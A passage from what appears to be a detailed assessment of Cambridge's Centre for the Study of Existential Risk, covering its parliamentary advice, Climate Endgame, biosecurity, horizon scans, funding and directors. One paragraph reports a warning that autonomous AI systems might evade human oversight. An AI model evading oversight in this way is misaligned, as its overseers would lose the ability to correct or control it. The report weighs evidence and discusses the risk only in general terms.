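The UN panel, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, gave special attention to the advice from CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, which is a better sign of quality than an invitation from a friendly committee. But CSER said only that the advice "may influence" policymakers. It made a stronger claim about Belfield and Avin's response to the EU's draft ethics guidelines, which it said had affected behaviour across Europe. CSER gave no evidence for this, and the guidelines were voluntary. Tallinn's seat on the expert group also makes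 it harder to tell what the written response added. The two submissions are good evidence that CSER had access to these bodies, but they do not establish that either body adopted its proposals.

### From Cambridge to policy institutes

People who left Cambridge also took CSER's ideas with them. Whittlestone, who had worked on AI at both CFI and CSER, became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks. There she helped to write evidence for a House of Commons inquiry. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* argued that regulators needed a wider group of organisations to provide expertise and find gaps in the rules. It added that Britain might need laws that covered many industries and anticipated future problems.

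This is close to what Whittlestone and her CSER colleagues had told the Lords. They had asked the government to invest in regulation, auditing and academic research so that outsiders could hold developers accountable. At the think tank she could make the same case as a full-time policy adviser. Cambridge lost a researcher, but her move probably made ministers more likely to hear these ideas.

The two organisations were already close. Hilton contributed to *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and the think tank based much of its campaigning on the report's ideas. The parliamentary group also gave advice and introductions to staff at both. When Brian and Hilton published their *Impact report* online, a reader from CSER replied that this help had been very useful and credited the whole network with the government's growing interest in catastrophic risk. That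 is plausible, but it makes CSER's contribution harder to separate from everyone else's.

People with policy experience also came to CSER. In 2019 Browne began to spend about a day a week there. Rumtin Sepasspour, an adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, came for four months to help the centre's researchers develop policy ideas. CSER then hired Clarissa Rios Rojas to work on public policy. These arrangements addressed a common weakness of academic advice, that researchers can describe a problem well but do not know what officials have the power to do about it.

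Britain's largest step on AI safety came in November 2023, when the government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI models so that the government does not have to rely on what developers say about them. In 2021, while Whittlestone was at Cambridge, she and Jack Clark had proposed government testing of this kind. This does not prove that their proposal influenced the government, since many other researchers had called for similar work, and by 2023 ChatGPT's success had made AI an urgent subject for ministers.

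### The same questions in 2026

Parliament has since returned to both subjects on which CSER advised it. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for peers on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI, after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that autonomous systems might one day evade human oversight. Beard had raised the possibility of catastrophic risk from AI in evidence in 2017, when far fewer people in Westminster were concerned about it. CSER was right to raise it early, whether or not its evidence helped change anyone's mind.

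In January 2026 the Lords appointed another committee on national resilience, to report by 30 November. Its inquiry covered how risks interact across sectors and countries, how to involve the whole of society, and what gaps remained in Britain's preparations, according to the Hazards Forum. The earlier committee had examined all these problems in 2021, with CSER's help. The new inquiry suggests that the government had not yet solved them.

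## Climate Endgame and research on systemic risk

CSER advised the Lords to study how disasters interact. Its own research on this subject deals largely with climate change, food supplies and infrastructure. The best-known example is *Climate Endgame*, which Kemp, Xu and colleagues published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. They asked whether climate change could make societies collapse worldwide or even drive humanity extinct. They argued that it could plausibly become a global catastrophe and that scientists had done too little to find out how, but they did not say that worldwide collapse or extinction was likely.

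Only one of the 11 authors, Luke Kemp, worked at CSER. The others included the climate scientists Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and Timothy Lenton, whose involvement probably made the subject harder to dismiss as alarmism.

### The neglect of extreme warming

Kemp and colleagues defined extreme climate change as warming of at least 3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. They cited a projection of 2.1 to 3.9 °C on the current path, so such warming is a real possibility. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had noted that few studies estimated its worldwide effects. A computer search of IPCC reports found that they covered warming of this size less than its likelihood would justify, though Kemp co-wrote that study, so it isn't independent support. A review of research on climate and health found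 that only 189 of 2,143 papers (9%) properly discussed more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

Researchers focus on warming of 1.5 to 2 °C partly because governments have agreed to aim for that range. Climate scientists also dislike sounding dramatic, and interacting risks are harder to model.

Cutting emissions reduces the risk of severe warming but does not rule it out, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Very high values are harder to exclude than very low ones. Warming could also release more greenhouse gas from thawing permafrost and burning forests. Some changes may become abrupt and irreversible once the temperature passes a threshold, or *tipping point*.

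Warming could cause a catastrophe without killing most of the victims directly. It might help start a war or spread a disease, or weaken several systems so that they fail together. It could also create *latent risk*, a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly when the survivors were least able to cope.

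Kemp and colleagues proposed research on four questions:

- How far could the climate change in the long term, and could it cause mass extinctions? One model suggests that about 2 °C of warming would trigger the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet.
- How could climate change kill or sicken very large numbers of people? They expected the main causes to be hunger, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes.
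- Which weaknesses in societies could turn a limited disaster into a much larger one?
- How can researchers combine these findings with knowledge of other dangers, such as new weapons, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"?

To combine the findings, "Climate Endgame" suggested running standard disaster scenarios through existing computer models to see where shortages would appear. It proposed that the public help decide how to respond to the results. It also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject none of the panel's 14 special reports had covered. The IPCC later settled on a single special report for its next cycle, on cities.

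### From heat to state failure

Losses in maize production might start a cascade. The chance that the world's top four maize regions will lose more than a tenth of their production in a given year is 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C.

Food prices then rise, and governments that fear shortages stop their farmers from exporting. This protects their citizens for a while but hurts everyone else. In a later CSER review, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues noted that such restrictions usually push prices up further.

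In this scenario, people in a poor country that imports much of its food can no longer afford to eat, and their government cannot afford to help them. Some leave and others protest. If ethnic groups were already in conflict, fighting becomes more likely. When the government loses control of its territory, farms and ports stop working, so there is even less food the following year. Neighbouring countries have to cope with refugees as well as the same high prices.

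Kemp and colleagues mapped the places likely to have an average annual temperature above 29 °C by about 2070. Around 2 billion people would live in them, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in countries that are already unstable. The map also marks the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, because a collapse near either could endanger people far away.

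The evidence becomes weaker at each step. Researchers can estimate how heat affects maize, but the link between climate and conflict is complicated, and Kemp and colleagues called climate only a possible risk factor. Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood used 41 studies to map the connections between climate change, food insecurity, deaths, conflict and emigration. Their work supports individual connections but does not give the probability that a food crisis in one region would bring down societies everywhere. Global trade can also relieve a local shortage.

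### Critics of *Climate Endgame*

The journal published three critical letters, each with a reply. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that the field had neglected it. About half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts were of very high-emissions scenarios that many experts now consider implausible. Kemp's heat map had a similar problem because it assumed heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy.

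Burgess and colleagues thought a more plausible high-end scenario would bring 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and cost roughly 2 to 15% of the world's economic output, though most countries would still become much richer. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can encourage terrible policies. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

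Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that using a high-emissions scenario differs from studying catastrophe, because a researcher can use one without asking whether societies would survive. They added that moderate emissions could still lead to high temperatures, and that moderate warming could be disastrous for fragile societies.

They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, its impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it at all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

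The 99% is an assumption, and at 99.9% the chance of catastrophe would be only 0.5%. The calculation also treats a bad result at any one layer as enough for catastrophe, but high emissions do great harm only if the climate responds and societies fail to cope. If catastrophe required bad results at several layers, it could be much less likely. The example shows that small risks can add up, but it is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues had the better argument about emissions, and Kemp and colleagues were right that few people had studied collapse.

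Kelman (2022), in *Connecting disciplines and decades*, complained that *Climate Endgame* ignored decades of research on disasters, including the "normal accidents" theory that failures are inevitable in some complex technologies. He also thought it used the idea of tipping points uncritically. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, accepted that the subject had a long history but said that little of the older work dealt with human extinction. They defended tipping points as well supported. Kelman made a good point about older research, and the 2025 CSER review, which Kemp co-wrote, cites the main book on normal accidents.

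Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* that talk of catastrophe would make people hopeless. They preferred research carried out with communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, small enough for trust but large enough to act. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that the two kinds of research could go together and that studies of hopeful and fearful messages had mixed results. On that evidence, the fear of causing despair is not a good reason to avoid research on catastrophe.

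People concerned with existential risk had a different objection. In an EA Forum discussion, *Climate change problem profile*, a commenter who had worked on climate risk for years could not understand how anyone put it "in the same ballpark" as AI, biological or nuclear risk. They could see how a biological disaster might kill over half of humanity within 20 years, but not how climate change could.

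Kemp (2023) argued that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question, partly because climate change is closely connected to other environmental problems. CSER's researchers prefer to ask how much each danger adds to the overall risk. This approach better describes how disasters happen, but a donor still has to decide whether climate or AI research would reduce that risk more, and *Climate Endgame* does not help with that comparison.

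### A common framework for climate and AI

CSER had developed a general method for studying catastrophes before Kemp arrived. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorted risks by the critical system they damage, how the damage spreads and why people fail to prevent it. CSER later gave the House of Lords a short version of this framework.

A *critical system* is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. Examples include the climate, the human body, food supplies and electricity. Damage can spread naturally, as when wind carries volcanic dust, or through human networks such as air travel. It spreads especially well when it involves something that copies itself, such as a virus or a computer worm. Prevention can fail because of individuals' mistakes, badly run institutions or poor cooperation between countries.

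The table applies the framework to the maize example and to a large cyberattack by AI agents.

| | Failed harvests | AI cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Food | Electricity, water and health care |
| Spread | Heat damages crops in several regions, and export bans raise prices everywhere | Malicious software copies itself through digital networks and reaches many countries at once |
| Individual failure | Politicians think only about the next election | Engineers ignore a warning about what a model can do |
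| Institutional failure | Governments keep too little food in reserve | A company releases the model before testing it properly |
| International failure | Countries do not agree to cut emissions or keep trade open | Countries do not share warnings or agree on safety rules |

Someone who studied only the AI model might overlook the electricity and water systems. If engineers can run a power station by hand, an attack on it does less harm, whether a person or an AI launched it. Manual control would also help after a solar storm or an ordinary software failure. Avin and colleagues made a similar argument for ways to produce food without sunlight, which an asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war could block.

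The framework also lets AI researchers learn from past accidents. Before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. Avin and colleagues considered this conflict of interest one of the failures the accident exposed. A government that wants a strong AI industry may face the same conflict when it regulates AI companies.

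But AI differs from most of the other dangers, such as heatwaves, because an AI system or a person using one might look for gaps in a country's defences. The framework is useful mainly for AI governance and for limiting damage when something goes wrong, and it offers little help with making an AI system behave as intended. Even there, as Avin and colleagues acknowledged, a measure that works against several risks is not automatically the best choice, because its cost and effectiveness matter too.

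CSER's researchers used these connections. Asaf Tzachor, who came to study food systems, led a paper with Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of using AI in farming. AI researchers also worked on climate change. Avin and Haydn Belfield joined Beard, Holt and three others in writing *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021), which applied the centre's methods to the subject. This took some of their time away from AI, though probably not much.

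### Volcanoes, investors and biodiversity

Lara Mani joined CSER to work on outreach but also studied volcanic risk. In 2022 she and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy published "Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare" in *Nature*. Mani had already helped show that even a smaller eruption could have global effects, because important infrastructure is clustered near some volcanoes. The ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade, and an eruption that closed a similar bottleneck could cost as much or more.

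This research may have helped CSER to raise money not tied to the environment. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its concern about AI, called the *Nature* article and *Climate Endgame* "agenda-setting" on the page for its $1 million grant.

Ellen Quigley, who became a postdoctoral researcher at the centre in spring 2019, studied how institutional investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, could reduce climate and biodiversity risks. These investors often own shares across the whole economy, so they cannot escape a global crisis by selling their shares in one company.

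Quigley also published a report on business school rankings and presented it at events in Shanghai and Davos. Four days later, the *Financial Times* said it would rethink its whole ranking method. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said the report had contributed to this decision. It may have, but such a quick response suggests the newspaper was already considering a change. Two dozen business leaders had also signed a letter in support.

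In March 2019 the Chancellor announced that the economist Partha Dasgupta, then chair of CSER's Management Board, would lead a government review of the economics of biodiversity, examining the connection between biodiversity and economic growth. *Climate Endgame* later included one of the review's ideas, that when the odds are unknown, a government can rank its options by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes. If it gives the worst outcome enough weight, it will choose a safe policy over one that is usually better but occasionally disastrous.

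The Dasgupta Review was probably the most prominent environmental work by anyone connected with CSER, but the centre deserves little of the credit because the review was not a CSER project and the government chose Dasgupta, who was already a distinguished economist. His role gave CSER a link to the Treasury. He had also organised workshops with the Vatican's academies, including one on biological extinction.

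### Polycrisis and *Goliath's Curse*

On 27 August 2024 CSER announced a *Polycrisis Research and Action Roadmap*. A *polycrisis* is a group of crises so entangled that together they do more harm than they would separately. For example, a pandemic might disrupt trade, raising food prices and causing unrest in countries already short of money.

CSER's 2025 review had 12 authors, nine of them at the centre. Arnscheidt and colleagues tried to connect this kind of research with the study of worst-case disasters. They argued that the danger depends on *hazards* such as asteroids or advanced AI, on how *vulnerable* societies are, and on how far societies' reactions *amplify* the damage. They borrowed a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once, and global trade works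 in a similar way.

Arnscheidt and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. AI could contribute to a catastrophe long before it matched human intelligence, by destabilising economies or increasing nuclear and biological risks. They also suggested that a small intervention in the control of computing power, which AI:FAR had studied, might have a large effect. The review makes useful connections, but it cites other people's research on AI more than it adds to it. They said that their framework was not a complete causal model and that talk of "systems" could hide the responsibility of particular people and companies.

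Kemp, who by 2025 also had a post at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in the United States, has emphasised that responsibility more. He had earlier blamed "agents of doom", a few organisations that endanger everyone else in pursuit of power and profit. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, for instance, and only a handful of companies lead AI development. If he is right, regulators can achieve a lot by concentrating on those few organisations.

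Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) extends the argument to past societies. He uses "Goliath" for a society built on domination, and argues that inequality gradually makes such societies fragile. He thinks a modern collapse would be far more dangerous than earlier ones, because countries now depend on one another and have much more destructive weapons. History is useful because nobody can experiment with collapse. But *Climate Endgame* advised care in drawing lessons from societies that existed before modern trade and technology, and there is no past example of a global AI industry.

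### Could the money have gone to AI?

The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which CSER thanked as a donor in 2019 or 2020, supported Simon Beard and Kennedy Mbeva's work on the 2025 review. A business school centre that studies endowments paid part of Quigley's salary. These two funders would probably not have funded AI safety research instead.

The two Templeton grants were more flexible. The first supported the 2018 classification as part of a project on extreme risks from technology, with AI as a main example. CSER also hired Kemp for that project, although his background was in climate policy and it could have chosen an AI specialist. Kemp did contribute to the centre's advice on AI governance. The second grant covered global risk in general. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists papers on climate change, population and AI in farming among its results,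 so CSER could have spent more of the grant on AI, but spending all of it on AI would have meant abandoning the project's purpose. Kemp and colleagues did not name a funder for *Climate Endgame*.

The Isaac Newton Trust's money was the most flexible, since CSER could use it to hire researchers in any relevant field. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists the award as £668,145 over five years towards salaries. That is more than twice the trust's average strategic grant at the time, and enough for two or three researchers at £50,000 a year each. The trust partly supported Constantin Arnscheidt, lead author of the 2025 review, whose research was mainly on systemic risk. If his funding came from the 2018 award, CSER could have spent it on an AI researcher instead.

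## Biological risk and horizon scanning

In summer 2016, Catherine Rhodes was the only researcher CSER listed under biotechnology and biosecurity. Nine years later, the centre had an assistant professor of health security with her own research group, and biological risk was one of its main subjects.

According to the University of Cambridge, Rhodes, who later became executive director, has worked to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The treaty has no inspectors, so it depends heavily on trust between countries and on scientists' caution.

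Lalitha Sundaram joined CSER as a research associate on biological risk. She had trained as a biologist and helped plan how to take a biological sensor for arsenic from the laboratory into the field, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*. She therefore had practical experience of the rules on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes, before she studied them at CSER. At a workshop that CSER held after its first horizon scan, she and Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute began drawing up a research agenda for biological catastrophes. They also wanted a systematic way to analyse extreme risks from synthetic biology, so that regulators could act in time.

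Lauren Holt studied how chronic disease might combine with other catastrophes, according to the World Economic Forum's page on her. A slow illness may cause less alarm than a sudden outbreak, but it could leave a population too weak to cope with the next disaster. Freya Jephcott worked on outbreaks whose cause is unknown at first, and CSER lists her as a co-author of a study of ten such cases. Both subjects suited a small centre because large medical institutes already did most of the research on familiar infectious diseases.

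Charlotte Hammer, an epidemiologist who had worked for public health agencies in Britain, Germany and Finland, became an assistant professor at CSER in January 2025. She studies how disasters, political instability and environmental damage combine to make epidemics more likely, according to CSER's *Charlotte Hammer*, so her research is close to the centre's work on systemic risk. Hammer lists four colleagues and 13 students in her group. When hantavirus broke out on a ship carrying people from several countries, journalists asked her to explain the response. She told the University of Cambridge that many of their questions, such as what to do with infected people and how governments would coordinate, had little to do with that virus.

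Sundaram now also has a post at Cambridge's new pandemic risk centre, based at CRASSH. The university received more than £5 million for a programme there on engineered pandemics, according to the University of Cambridge's *Senior Research Associate (biological determinants of pandemic risk)*. CFI opened next to CSER in a similar way in 2016.

### BioRISC

The Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, or BioRISC, launched at the Houses of Parliament in 2019. Rhodes is a senior research associate at both BioRISC and CSER. The college defines biosecurity broadly, to include biological weapons, laboratory accidents, invasive species such as the quagga mussel, and diseases of people, animals and plants. The argument for studying these together is that an invasive species and a new virus both do most harm in places that have no defences against them, so a method for predicting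 or stopping one may help with the other.

One of BioRISC's methods is the *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with a failure and works back through the events that could have caused it. Preliminary results for invasive species in British rivers and lakes suggest that the most effective measure is to stop them reaching the country, followed by early action once they arrive.

Much of this work has little to do with human extinction. For example, the BioRISC team collected data from more than 200 publications on how to control ten invasive plants. BioRISC belongs to the college, so its projects did not necessarily use CSER's money, though a donor who cared only about catastrophic pandemics might see such work as a distraction. The team became skilled at gathering evidence, which proved useful in 2020.

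### How a horizon scan works

CSER had been running horizon scans since Bonnie Wintle arrived in 2016. Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, described the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. CSER and BioRISC ran this scan together, using a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate":

1. A panel of six recruited 38 experts from six continents. The experts each proposed two to five issues that were new, plausible and important, and the organisers merged the duplicates to make a list of 83.
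2. Each expert privately gave every issue a score of up to 1,000 and said whether they had heard of it before. The organisers kept the 41 issues that scored highest.
3. At least two experts researched each of these issues as "cynics". On 9 October 2019, 25 of the 38 experts met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had.
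4. The experts scored the issues again, still in private, and kept the top 20.

Some experts give higher scores than others, so the organisers converted every score into a *z-score*. If an expert's scores have a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s* (a measure of how widely they vary), a score of *x* becomes (*x* − *m*)/*s*. Suppose one expert's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 800 with a standard deviation of 50. A 600 from the first expert and an 850 from the second both become 1.

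The organisers did not ask the group to agree, and private scoring let junior researchers disagree with famous professors without anyone knowing. The organisers also secretly told two experts to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The group shortlisted six of the nine speculative issues and put four in the final 20, whereas two ordinary participants would have supplied about one of the final issues between them.

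The discussion seems to have mattered, since 11 of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that the discussion had changed people's minds. But 13 of the experts missed the workshop, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, so some of the change may reflect who attended, and any changes of mind did not necessarily improve the experts' judgement.

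The issues were also less new than the organisers had hoped. On average, 69% of the experts had already heard of each issue on the final list. A scan like this is probably more useful to officials, who may know few of the issues, than to specialists.

### Looking back at the 2017 scan

The first bioengineering scan, published in 2017, drew on 27 experts in Britain and the United States and also produced 20 issues. Kemp and colleagues picked out four of those issues that had developed by 2020.

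| Issue | When the experts expected it to matter | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes in November 2018 |
| Better photosynthesis in crops | within 5 years | Researchers made photosynthesis 17% more efficient in one study, and the plants produced about 20% more biomass in the field |
| Military research in bioengineering | within 5 years | The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on tissue repair and mosquito-repellent skin |
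| Adaptable vaccine technologies for pandemics | after more than 10 years | Developers adapted existing technologies to make COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 |

(Kemp and colleagues dated He's announcement to late 2019, a year too late.)

The experts were right that vaccine technology would be important but expected it to take much longer. The entry on military research was hardly a prediction, because the research was already being funded. Kemp and colleagues chose these examples themselves and told the journal's reviewers that a full assessment would need a separate study, so the four successes do not give a success rate for all 20 issues. There is also no evidence that the scan helped anyone prepare, and vaccine developers already knew that their technology might be useful in a pandemic.

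The 2020 scan has had some success too. Its experts expected designing proteins for particular purposes to become important within five years, partly because machine learning was getting better at predicting proteins' shapes. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for protein design and for predicting protein structures with AI. The experts put replacement organs from pigs more than ten years away, but surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022. Such operations are still experimental, so this forecast may yet prove right for ordinary patients. On this limited evidence, the scans have been better at identifying important developments than at predicting when they will happen.

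### The World Health Organization's scans

Luke Kemp then worked on horizon scanning for the World Health Organization (WHO), whose *Emerging trends and technologies* names him as a consultant and one of four organisers of a global scan. Experts in the scan identified 15 technologies and scientific advances that could significantly affect health over the next two decades. They did the work in 2020 and 2021, and WHO published the results on 11 March 2022, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Featured Analysis* (2022).

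Kemp also prepared a companion report on "dual-use" concerns, according to CSER. Dual-use research is meant to help people, but someone could also use it to harm them. A list of promising technologies could easily leave out this danger.

The project belonged to WHO, which had set up a foresight team to help its member states plan ahead. But WHO hired a CSER researcher, Kemp, which is better evidence of the centre's reputation than CSER's own accounts of its influence. The hire also supports the case for a centre with a broad scope, since Kemp had learned a method there that he could use far outside climate policy.

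### The COVID-19 pandemic

In March 2020 BioRISC's team and researchers from 13 other institutions carried out a *solution scan*, listing ways to slow the spread of COVID-19 while letting people keep some of their normal lives. A list like this can give officials options they had not considered, though they still need to find out how well each one works and what it would cost.

Many of CSER's staff worked on the scan. According to CSER, those who co-wrote the resulting report included Rhodes, Sundaram and Clarissa Rios Rojas, as well as Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked mainly on AI. More than 70 media outlets covered the scan, according to St Catharine's College. The college also claimed that several countries had used it in their planning, but did not name them.

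In April 2020 BioRISC began a review of how diseases pass from animals to people and how to prevent future epidemics. CSER set up a project, Lessons from COVID-19, on how to respond better to catastrophes. Simon Beard co-wrote a report on mental health during the pandemic.

CSER had taken pandemics seriously well before 2020. The parliamentary group for future generations had held a meeting on Britain's readiness for one. In 2019, BioRISC brought together specialists in viruses, human and animal health, and conservation to choose the most important research questions in biosecurity. Several of these became urgent when COVID-19 arrived. The pandemic made it easier to explain why a centre like CSER should exist, but it was far less severe than the disasters CSER was founded to study. CSER's researchers were among thousands of scientists working on the emergency.

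### Advice on biosecurity and biological weapons

In September 2019, a few months before the first known cases of COVID-19, BioRISC sent two pieces of evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on biosecurity and human health, one on how universities and companies could inform policy and the other on international governance. CSER's researchers later contributed to two submissions on the government's biological security strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote one of them with specialists in biological weapons and conservation.

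Des Browne, who worked with both BioRISC and CSER, raised the subject with ministers and in the House of Lords. He also arranged talks with Pool Re, which insures losses from terrorism in Britain, about how to cover a biological attack. An insurer that has to estimate the losses from such an attack has a reason to study what would reduce them.

Sundaram has had more direct access to government. She sits on an advisory panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology and spent part of her time on secondment to the Foreign Office's arms control research unit. These roles probably taught her more about what officials can do than writing a submission could have, and probably made it easier for officials to ask her advice.

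BioRISC's work also reached discussions of the Biological Weapons Convention. BioRISC helped to run and pay for a workshop, led by Sam Weiss Evans, that resulted in an article in *Science*. "Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance", which Evans wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, treats existing attempts to govern risky biology as experiments from which others could learn. The United States mentioned this approach in a working paper for a meeting of experts on the convention. Anyone can check that reference, unlike most of the influence that CSER has claimed, but a working paper does not bind any government.

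### AI in biology and in horizon scanning

AI that helps scientists design medicines could also help someone cause harm. How much it increases the danger is hard to judge, because making a biological weapon takes much more than information. On 30 May 2025 CSER advertised for a research associate to study how AI might affect biosecurity, deliberately or by accident, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025). The researcher would also examine why some advances had caused more concern than others, which is sensible because both exaggeration and complacency could do harm. But the post was for only 12 months, which is short for such a difficult subject.

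CSER seems to have appointed another research associate in January 2026 to study AI in pandemic preparedness, probably Anthony Torres-Ruesta, whom Hammer lists as the research associate in her group. Sundaram also works on AI and biosecurity. On 13 March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its homepage, CSER listed *A Labour of Harm*, a publication on AI and the acquisition of biological weapons.

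The same homepage lists *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*, by Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, dated 17 February 2026. The scan used the IDEA procedure and cited the 2020 bioengineering scan as one of its models. Its 27 experts, all from Britain and the United States, reduced 72 issues to 14. They expected seven of these to emerge within five years, including personal tutoring by AI and the loss of basic skills among students who leave their thinking to it. They thought that later, students might rely more on AI companions than on their teachers, and universities might no longer exist as physical places.

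None of the participants disputed that AI was already transforming higher education. As Beard and colleagues acknowledged, people who agree to spend days discussing a subject are likely to think it important. Private scoring protects experts from group pressure, but it cannot introduce an opinion that none of them holds. The bioengineering scan's organisers had appointed devil's advocates to try to address this.

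The university scan adds to the amount of CSER's AI work, but only one of its 14 issues was directly about existential risk. That issue was students' need to learn how to help society reduce dangers such as those from AI and nuclear war.

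## Directors, endowment and teaching since 2022

CSER has hired two directors since 2022, both on fixed terms. Like most of the centre's researchers, they depended on temporary funding. CSER has tried to become more financially secure by teaching a master's degree, which earns fees every year, and by raising an endowment for a professorship.

### Matthew Connelly and the five-year post

On 1 July 2022 CSER announced that it was looking for a new director to serve a fixed term. In May 2023 it announced that Matthew Connelly, a professor of international and global history at Columbia University, would take over that July (CSER 2023).

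The Future of Life Institute said in July 2023, on the page for its $1 million grant to CSER, that its support over the previous year had allowed the centre to fund a director for five years. It said the centre could not have recruited one without that support. The page does not make clear whether the director's salary came from that grant or an earlier one. Over five years, $1 million is $200,000 a year, or nearly £160,000 at the time. That is probably more than a professor cost, so some of the grant may have been for other work.

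Connelly was not an AI specialist. He had run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats, including nuclear war and pandemics, and led a project that used data science to study state secrecy. His book *Fatal Misconception* is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion", which critics of *Climate Endgame* had used as their example of how fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies.

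He stayed for about eighteen months. Columbia offered him the post of vice dean for AI initiatives, according to CSER's advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, which closed in November 2024. CSER still lists him as a research affiliate and advisory board member.

### S. M. Amadae and the one-year post

CSER offered much worse terms the second time. The post was initially for one year, starting in January 2025, and the director could work part-time or on secondment from another employer. The year would give the centre time to argue for a permanent post, "conditional on the success" of its new master's degree. The director would also have to raise money and help secure CSER's long-term place in the university.

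Few people with an international reputation would give up a permanent job to become CSER's director. A secondment made the offer more realistic, because the new director could go back afterwards. In March 2025, S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki and already a CSER research affiliate, started as director. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at Helsinki, where she had directed an international master's programme since 2021. That experience was useful because CSER's next permanent post depended on a master's degree.

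The Future of Life Institute's support was meant to cover five years, of which Connelly had used about one and a half. There is no public explanation of what happened to the rest of the money. It may have been tied to Connelly, or CSER may have spent it on something else or kept part of it to pay Amadae. At least some of it was probably unavailable for a longer appointment, since the centre would otherwise have had little reason to advertise the next directorship for a term of only one year.

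Amadae was still director on 5 May 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*. The advertised year had ended by then, so CSER must have extended her appointment or given her a new one. Neither the university nor the centre has announced that the directorship is permanent. If she has kept her post in Helsinki, her own employment is fairly secure, but CSER could still need a third director in a few years.

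### How a degree can pay for lasting posts

A degree brings in new students and fees every year, unlike a research grant, and the university must keep teaching the students it admits. A department can therefore ask for a lecturer paid from the university's regular income, who can do research when not teaching.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 students a year each pay £20,000 for a course, for a total of £400,000. If the university keeps half for buildings, libraries and central services, the remaining £200,000 would pay for nearly three lecturers who each cost £70,000. With ten students, the remainder would pay for only one. CSER made the appointment of a permanent director conditional on the degree's success because the university could not know, until the students came, whether it would have the income.

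Teaching also takes time away from research. Each student on CSER's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience gets ten hours of individual supervision, according to the University of Cambridge. Twenty students would need 200 hours of supervision, on top of at least 48 hours of seminars, an eight-hour module on methods for studying the future, and marking. Before the course began, CSER looked for supervisors outside its staff, which spread the work and gave students a wider choice of subjects.

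The one-year MPhil took its first students in October 2025. It was described as "popular" in a job advertisement that December, after only one term. Cambridge has since opened applications for October 2027 and added a PhD in the same subject. According to the University of Cambridge, MPhil students who wanted to continue previously had to apply to another faculty, but the new doctorate lets CSER train researchers itself, on subjects such as AI governance.

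### AI in the master's degree

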